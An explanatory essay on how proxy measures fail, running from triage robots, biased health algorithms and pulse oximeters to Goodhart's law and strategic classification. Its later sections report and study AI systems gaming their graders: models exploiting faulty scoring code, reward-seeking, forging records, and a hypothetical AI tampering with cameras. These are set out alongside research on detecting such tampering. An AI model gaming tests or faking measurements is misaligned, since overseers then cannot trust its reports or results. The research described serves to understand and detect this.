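A responder has to reach a casualty to feel for a pulse. In the Triage Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, drones and ground robots worked from a distance to assess volunteers and mannequins with simulated injuries. Early results were poor. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists 2024 scores for 33 runs, 13 of which scored zero.

The team of Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues came fourth of 11 that year and describes its system in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025). Its robots had to report nine signs, such as severe bleeding and open eyes, for each of 20 casualties, or 180 assessments in all. The detectors alone returned 55 and got 25 right. The team then added a Bayesian network, which infers missing signs from observed ones. Three emergency medicine experts helped set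 its probabilities, so that a lost leg, for example, counts as strong evidence of severe bleeding. With the network, the system returned 171 assessments and got 96 right, or 53% of the 180.

Much of that gain came from inference. The detectors produced no head-injury result for any casualty, but the network inferred one for 19 casualties and was right about 15. If most of the casualties had no head wound, answering "normal" every time would have done about as well. The system was right about severe bleeding in 12 of 19 cases, and guessing at random would do at least that well 18% of the time. It did better on breathing difficulty, with 16 of 19 correct. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026), a later paper by the same team, reports that the robots never found the twentieth casualty.

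A machine that can't touch casualties can't detect some medical signs. In Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a competitor points out that a medic rolls a casualty over to check the back for blood, which the robots don't do. In *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate heart rate from tiny colour changes in the skin, but movement, poor light and anything covering the skin interfere with the signal.

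The contest's scoring also treated a missed severe bleed as no worse than a false alarm. DARPA's *Systems Competition* sets out the 2025 rules, under which a correct report on severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2. If *p* is the probability that a casualty is bleeding severely, reporting "present" earns 6*p* − 2 points on average and reporting "absent" earns 4 − 6*p*, so "present" is the better report only when *p* is above 0.5. A medic who thinks a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check should check anyone with at least a 5% chance of severe bleeding.

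The finals of the DARPA Triage Challenge took place in Texas in November 2026. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a simulated tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties, some trapped in cellars and others walking around asking for help. DARPA awarded the grand prize of $1.5 million to RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, for "most lives saved" when machines and medics worked together. The runner-up, DART, had won three of the four tests of the machines' own abilities: finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries.

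"Lives saved" overstates what the judges measured. Under the finals scoring in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, 20% of the score depended on the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time, and half depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified people.

DARPA ran a second contest on real hospital data, in which algorithms predicted who would need a life-saving intervention. The need for an intervention is a closer proxy than breathing rate for how much a patient would benefit from treatment, but hospital records show who received an intervention, which isn't always who needed it. The best team in 2025 scored 25.87 with extensive medical records and 25.53 with vital signs alone, so the records added very little to its score.

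### Cost in place of illness

Hospitals also ration help that isn't urgent. Jacobs and Wallach's example of using predicted cost as a proxy for need comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The researchers had a commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and training label as well as the patients' medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get.

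The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital automatically considered patients with the top 3% of scores for a programme with extra nursing and easier appointments, and asked doctors about patients with lower scores.

The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than white patients' 3.8. Black patients' blood pressure, diabetes and other measured conditions were also less well controlled.

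The algorithm was good at its stated task of predicting costs, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it did so equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had less access to care.

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. A more realistic experiment trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the label.

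| Label the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

So the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which reproduced the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

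The repair required access to the label, measurements of illness not derived from cost, and a manufacturer willing to change its product. It didn't require new patients, sensors or a more sophisticated model. Later work suggests that the check can be done with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the same three labels using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

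The new label is still a proxy. A chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see doctors will still look healthier than they are. If two groups each have 400 conditions, and doctors have diagnosed 90% in one and 75% in the other, the records show 360 and 300. A count of conditions also doesn't show who would benefit from the programme. Extra nursing may help a patient with two uncontrolled conditions much more than a patient with five well-controlled ones. To find out who benefits, the hospital would have to offer the programme to randomly chosen patients and compare their outcomes with those of patients who weren't offered it.

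*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's own result makes it unlikely that the hospital was atypical, but other products may behave differently. How often patients use health care can also distort a model through its input variables. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither is related to strokes, but both are more common in the records of people who see doctors often.

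### The sepsis model

A model can have roughly the right target and still predict it badly. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that requires prompt antibiotics. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

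Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases. All but 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had already received timely antibiotics, so for most of the others the alert gave doctors little information they hadn't already acted on. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

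The model seemed more accurate than it was partly because its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors write when they already suspect an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, and the model then ranked about 53% of pairs correctly.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The new version relies less on doctors' orders, and Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also means no single accuracy figure applies to the product. Each hospital has to test its own version, counting only predictions that arrive early enough to change treatment.

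Even the old version could be useful if staff acted on its alerts. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 598 emergency patients at a hospital in Cleveland, in which the alert went to a pharmacist as well as to the doctors. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The pharmacist may explain much of the difference, since the trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together against ordinary care.

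### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Both kinds of model depend on measurements, which can be less accurate for some patients than for others. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each gets through. Melanin also absorbs light, and manufacturers calibrated many devices mainly on people with light skin.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), by Michael Sjoding and colleagues, compared oximeter readings with laboratory measurements of arterial blood. Oximeter readings of 92% to 96% usually reassure a doctor, but at the University of Michigan the true oxygen saturation was below 88% for 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In older data from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

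Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the same finger tends to produce the same error. A correction for race would be crude, since skin tone varies widely among people who call themselves Black. The camera method that Hughes and colleagues tried for heart rate also depends on light reflected from skin, so it needs testing across skin tones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a warning about the problem in February 2021. In January 2025 it proposed that manufacturers test each medical oximeter on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. Its 2013 guidance had asked for ten, at least two of them with dark skin. The proposal doesn't cover the oximeters that shops sell as wellness products, which many people used at home during the pandemic. New testing rules also would not correct devices already in hospitals.

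The cost algorithm had the wrong target, the sepsis model made weak predictions, and the oximeter is a biased sensor. Researchers need a different comparison to detect each fault. They detect a wrong target by comparing the label with a separate measure of illness, and weak prediction by comparing scores with what later happened to patients in a new hospital. To detect sensor bias, they compare readings with those from a better instrument, separately for each skin tone. Each fault also needs its own repair. For example, choosing a new label would change what the cost algorithm predicts but wouldn't correct an oximeter.

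### Language models at the triage desk

Most American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Levels 1 and 2 are for people who need life-saving treatment at once or can't safely wait. Levels 3 to 5 depend on how many resources, such as scans and blood tests, the nurse expects a patient to use, so they measure something closer to cost than to urgency.

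Nurses often choose the wrong level. In *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index* (2023), Dana Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments and judged each level by the care the patient later received. Nurses had rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they were and 28.9% as more urgent. Few patients are in immediate danger, so the first figure can be low even if nurses underrate many of those who are. Among patients who later needed a life-stabilising intervention, nurses had placed only 66% in the top two levels.

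These errors complicate any study that uses nurses' decisions as the right answer. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) has language models compare pairs of patients from a Boston hospital and uses the nurse's triage level as the ground truth. If nurses there were wrong as often as in California, a model that was always right would agree with them only 68% of the time. Each patient's data also includes an oxygen reading, so any oximeter error enters the models' input.

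Researchers in Vilnius avoided this problem by using published case reports. In results Renata Jukneviciene presented at a European conference in 2025, ChatGPT chose the right level for 50% of cases, compared with 66% for 44 nurses and 71% for six doctors. But they tested GPT-3.5, which was already old by then.

Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found the unreliable crisis banner in their 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, also measured how well the service triaged medical cases. They wrote 60 cases, made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race, sex and relatives' comments, and compared the service's advice with doctors' judgements. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases,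 it was much more likely to change its advice when a friend or relative played the symptoms down.

The fair comparison for that 52% is the 34% of high-risk patients whom the Californian nurses missed, not their 3.3%. But the nurses saw real patients, and the researchers had chosen some cases because they were difficult, so the gap may not reflect a difference in skill.

In an emergency department, the evidence also arrives piece by piece. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tests models on choosing a triage level from a conversation, in some cases with extra reasoning or instructions to list the vital signs and warning symptoms first. It concludes that the models stick too closely to the patient's opening complaint. That would be dangerous for someone who comes in with indigestion and mentions pain in the left arm five minutes later.

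Lansiaux (2025), in *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models*, reports that a language model scored higher than nurses on seven months of French hospital data, with a composite score of 2.5 against −4.3. The composite score doesn't show how many patients either would have left waiting too long, which a hospital would want to know before changing its procedures.

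A hospital could also use a model as a second opinion. If a nurse misses 34 of 100 high-risk patients, a model misses 52 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 18. If the same subtle symptoms mislead both, they could both miss as many as 34, in which case the model would add only false alarms. Average accuracy would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a hospital could have the model rate patients for a few months without showing nurses the ratings, then check which of the nurses' misses it had caught.

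## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy the proxy

Patients may change what they say if they learn which answers get them seen sooner, whereas their pulse doesn't rise because a hospital has started using it for triage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emergency patients need urgent care. Of those, 80 report chest pain, as do 20 of the other 900, so chest pain has a precision of 80% as a proxy for urgency. If patients learn that reporting chest pain shortens the wait, and 10% of the remaining 880 non-urgent patients falsely report it, 188 patients report chest pain and precision falls to 43%, even though no one's medical condition has changed.

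When people only read a proxy, its errors stay roughly the same as those testers found. But anyone who gains by scoring well, such as a patient or a company that profits from consent clicks, has a reason to look for the errors and exploit them. Training a machine-learning system can exploit them too. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If a bad response happens to score well, training will produce more like it, even if the system has no intention to deceive anyone.

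### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart needs only selection. Suppose a school's software gives each pupil a distress score

*M* = *G* + *N*,

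where *G* is the pupil's true distress relative to the average and *N* is independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected distress of a pupil who scores *m* is

E(*G* | *M* = *m*) = *m* × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_N²),

where σ_G² and σ_N² are the variances of the distress and the noise. If the variances are equal, a pupil who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The formula isn't really needed here. Distress and noise have the same distribution, so neither is likelier to account for more of the 4, and on average each contributes half. A counsellor with one free appointment should still offer it to the highest scorer, but should expect that pupil to be less distressed than the score suggests.

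*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair, since the relation between score and distress hasn't collapsed. Manheim and Garrabrant include the effect because it occurs with every inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high proxy scores leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relation between the proxy and its target. Among people who keep a consent form open for between ten seconds and five minutes, those who take longer have probably understood more, but someone who kept it open for nine hours probably wasn't reading it for most of that time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayes' theorem can correct the regressional form, whereas the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning. Garrabrant's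 original *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing options with high proxy scores that still fall within the range in which the proxy was learned.

In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the proxy without changing the goal. Pain changes facial expressions, so a hospital ward that relieves its patients' pain will lower their facial pain scores. Giving every patient a drug that blocks the facial muscles would also lower the scores, but it wouldn't relieve the pain.

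Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. For example, a regulator might count clicks on "accept" as a sign that visitors agree to tracking, and a website that earns money from tracking can then hide the "reject" button. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect if the regulator's own reward creates the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward.

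### When more optimization does harm

In the school example, a higher score always meant higher expected distress. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether this holds depends on the tails of the error, or how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is merely useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, which long tails make more likely.

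A small change to the example shows why. Suppose distress and ordinary noise both have a standard deviation of 1, but one reading in 100 is a glitch whose noise has a standard deviation of 10. A pupil who scores 4 now has an expected distress of about 1.9, nearly the same as before. A pupil who scores 8 has an expected distress of about 0.1, because a score that high is almost certainly a glitch. A counsellor who picks the highest scorer now does worse than one who picks a pupil with a 4.

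A proxy can cause harm even when it measures everything it includes perfectly, if it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible course of events, with invented starting values and no attribute allowed below zero.

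| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| What the system maximizes | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Total utility | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, because the system gives up diversity and well-being when there is plenty of both, and a team that stopped testing at this stage would report a success. Further optimization goes past the best point and leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

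The general theorem assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute, that limited resources force trade-offs between them, and that the system keeps pushing a fixed objective towards its maximum. It also assumes that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, if *U*(*s*) is the utility of state *s* and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 is the resource constraint, the set

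{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

must be closed and bounded for every utility level *u*. Under these conditions, any objective that omits even one attribute eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

That last proviso matters because the damage in the table stops when diversity and well-being reach zero, and a real omitted value may also have a tolerable minimum. The theorem doesn't predict how soon the harm begins, so a weak optimizer might never get past the stage where everybody gains. Some omitted values also rise along with the measured ones. Patients on a ward that treats pain well may sleep better too, even if nobody asked for that, at least until the trade-offs begin.

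Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The system could keep every unmentioned attribute constant, but that is hard when nobody has a list of them. Or people could regularly revise the objective to include whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a similar case from economics. People can rarely write a contract that covers everything, so they plan to renegotiate, and designers should expect to do the same with objectives.

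### When people respond to the rule

The people being classified can also optimize for the proxy. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a classifier, and Contestant, who knows what it is, can change his features at a cost before Jury classifies him. Jury aims to classify him correctly according to his original features. For some kinds of cost, the paper gives efficient algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error.

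Suppose a clinic offers counselling to anyone who scores at least 60 on a distress questionnaire, and applicants are willing to exaggerate by up to 10 points to get an appointment. Anyone with a true score of 50 or more can then get in. If the clinic raises the threshold to 70 and everyone exaggerates when it would get them in, the clinic accepts everyone with a true score of at least 60 and nobody else, as it intended. But if 100 applicants have true scores from 60 to 69, and 30 of them answer honestly, the clinic turns those 30 away. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work showing that protection against manipulation can burden some groups more than others, and in this example the burden falls on honest applicants.

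The clinic also can't know that the right correction is 10 points. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people manipulate in ways that differ substantially from what the rational model predicts.

Classical models treat every response to a classifier as manipulation, but *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) is part of newer work in which people's efforts to change the classifier's decision can also change the outcome it predicts. Which model fits depends on the category. A 14-year-old can't become 16 through effort, so repeating an age check until it passes is always manipulation. A fighter who permanently leaves his unit and goes home changes his legal status as well as his appearance. A website that makes refusing as easy as accepting will get fewer clicks on "accept", but each will be better evidence of consent.

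*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) simulates people who ask a language model how to respond to a published decision rule, and assumes that real improvement usually takes more effort than gaming the rule. Whoever writes the rule can sometimes reduce that difference in effort. For example, a regulator that rewards websites for a high acceptance rate encourages them to hide the reject button, since that is the easiest way to raise the rate. If the regulator checked the design of the consent banner instead, the easiest response would be to make the banner fairer. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) concludes more generally that designers should treat classifiers as incentive schemes and judge them by the behaviour they cause as well as by their accuracy.

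### Securing the picture and losing the thing

A learning system can change a measurement in ways its developers don't understand. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and another searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Keeping the diamond safe produces a good video, but so does replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera. Similarly, a hospital ward system rewarded for calm faces on camera could either relieve patients' pain or paralyse their muscles.

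More cameras would help, but the researchers don't want to rely on them, because the system searches for plans that look good on every camera. They propose questioning the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has covered the lens with a photograph, it must in some sense have taken the photograph into account. The problem is how to train it to report the photograph.

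The obvious method is to train a "reporter" on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers are identical whenever the person would be right, so training can't distinguish them. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a pair of cases that separates the two reporters. The diamond is safe in one case and gone in the other, but the camera shows the same thing in both, so the simulator has to give the same answer both times.

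*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. The proof assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and that the strategy has no preference among systems that perform equally well in training. The paper also proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and a system can learn to predict them, every fully capable system will end up imitating the evaluator.

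The main theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest reporter, but training could still produce one. Training methods favour some solutions over others, perhaps simpler ones, and the honest reporter might be simpler than one that has to model a human observer, though nobody has shown this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that distinguishes a statement of fact from a report of what somebody would say, so that people can ask it about the fact directly. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, so this design would need a training method that favours the honest predictor over an equally accurate imitator.

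### Detecting tampering from the inside

Another way round the theorem is to use evidence other than behaviour, such as a model's internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested this on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer even when the output was wrong.

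*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of examples in which several measurements can all be positive even though the desired outcome didn't occur. In one set, a short program stores a diamond in a virtual vault, and three measurements check the diamond's shine, its hardness and the vault's list of contents. Some programs remove the diamond and fake all three measurements. The detector is trained on simple programs, for which the measurements are always right, and on harder ones, for which the training data doesn't show whether the diamond is still there. In the harder training examples, one in five of the all-positive results was false.

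One of the more successful ideas was to learn from botched attempts at tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered, just as Jorge Molina's account appearing in two places at once was a sign that it didn't track one man. The detector learns what such cases look like inside the model, then searches for the same signs when all the measurements agree. This worked best on stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and sometimes forges the bank records, though it still did much worse than a detector trained on the true answers. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to judge whether computer code worked correctly, simple baselines did better than the new methods. That dataset had no botched attempts to learn from, and there would also be none if every attempt at tampering succeeded.

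Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also had mixed results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Their detectors flagged unusual internal activity very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake.

### Models that exploit their graders

These experiments mostly used deception that the researchers had built in. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models from several developers that devised their own. METR, an independent evaluator, saw them exploit faults in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores without solving the problem. The models could say that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked, so they hadn't misunderstood the task.

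Reward hacking rates vary widely between models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), published in November, gave eight coding models 20 tasks, three times each. More of the models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of what they could solve, which makes sense, since a shortcut is most useful when an honest attempt may fail. The paper concludes that the problems users had reported in earlier Claude models no longer appear in recent ones. In December, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

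Developers can greatly reduce the behaviour, but it is harder to know why a model has stopped. OpenAI researchers studied this in July 2026, and 钟 (2026), in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, describes a case in which a model asked for a random odd number answered 4, because leftover data suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers. The researchers distinguish reward hacking, which exploits a fault in the scoring, from reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly without ever exploiting a fault.

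To measure how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its work, researchers trained two copies of a model on documents that attributed opposite preferences to the grader, such as for or against a harmless style of code, and compared the copies' work. The difference between the copies grew over the course of reinforcement learning. It stayed near zero when the documents set the user's preferences against the developer's, with no grader involved. The models had received no safety training, so the result may not carry over to released products. But in tests where honesty conflicted with finishing a task, the honesty of versions from later in training depended heavily on what they believed the grader rewarded. A model could therefore score high on an honesty test merely because it recognized the test.

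Reward models, which learn to predict the ratings people would give, can also teach habits that nobody intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, which picked up the habit too. A reward model that gave slightly higher scores to sympathetic-sounding answers could spread that habit for much longer before anyone objected, because a sympathetic tone is harder to notice than goblins.

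### Does a language-model judge solve the problem?

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria written in ordinary language. This has advantages over scoring fixed features. A program that counts sympathetic phrases will reward a reply that contains nothing else, but a good judge can detect that the reply ignored the question. Language models also apply many moral concepts fairly well to written cases, and a developer can correct a rubric by editing a sentence.

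*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what can still go wrong with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

The judge's bias includes preferences such as favoring long or confident answers. Suppose a support chatbot learns to open every reply with a paragraph about how hard the user's situation must be. The paragraph makes the reply less useful, lowering its true quality by 1 point, but the judge's bias adds 2. The score rises by 1, so training reinforces the paragraph.

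*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a very similar case. Because the judge gave great weight to certain keywords, a program that was automatically improving another model's instructions began wrapping every explanation in meaningless stock text full of those keywords. The text broke no rule, and the scores went up. The developers had also adjusted the judge until it agreed with people on 80% of a small set of cases, but it agreed with them on only 51.9% of the full set. In effect, they had optimized the judge for the small set, which produced the same kind of failure that the judge was supposed to detect in other systems.

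*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) traces the weakness to the ambiguity of ordinary language, which lets a response satisfy the wording of a criterion while violating its meaning. It reports that more capable judges and more specific rubrics can affect how easily such responses are caught. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training, and describes another method that randomly drops some criteria at each step so that the rubric varies during training. These repairs are worthwhile, but they all act on the rubric's wording or on how the rubric is applied in training.

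A better judge makes fewer mistakes about what "consent" or "distress" means, but it still sees only the record, which the model in training now writes. The judge can tell from a transcript whether the chatbot's reply sounded kind, but not whether the person felt any better the next day.

A developer could survey a random sample of users the next day and keep their answers out of training. The answers are still a proxy, but the chatbot hasn't been trained to improve them. They become somewhat less reliable once the developer uses them to choose which version to release. If 50 versions are equally good and the survey measures each with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the top-scoring version will, on average, look about 4.5 points better than it is.
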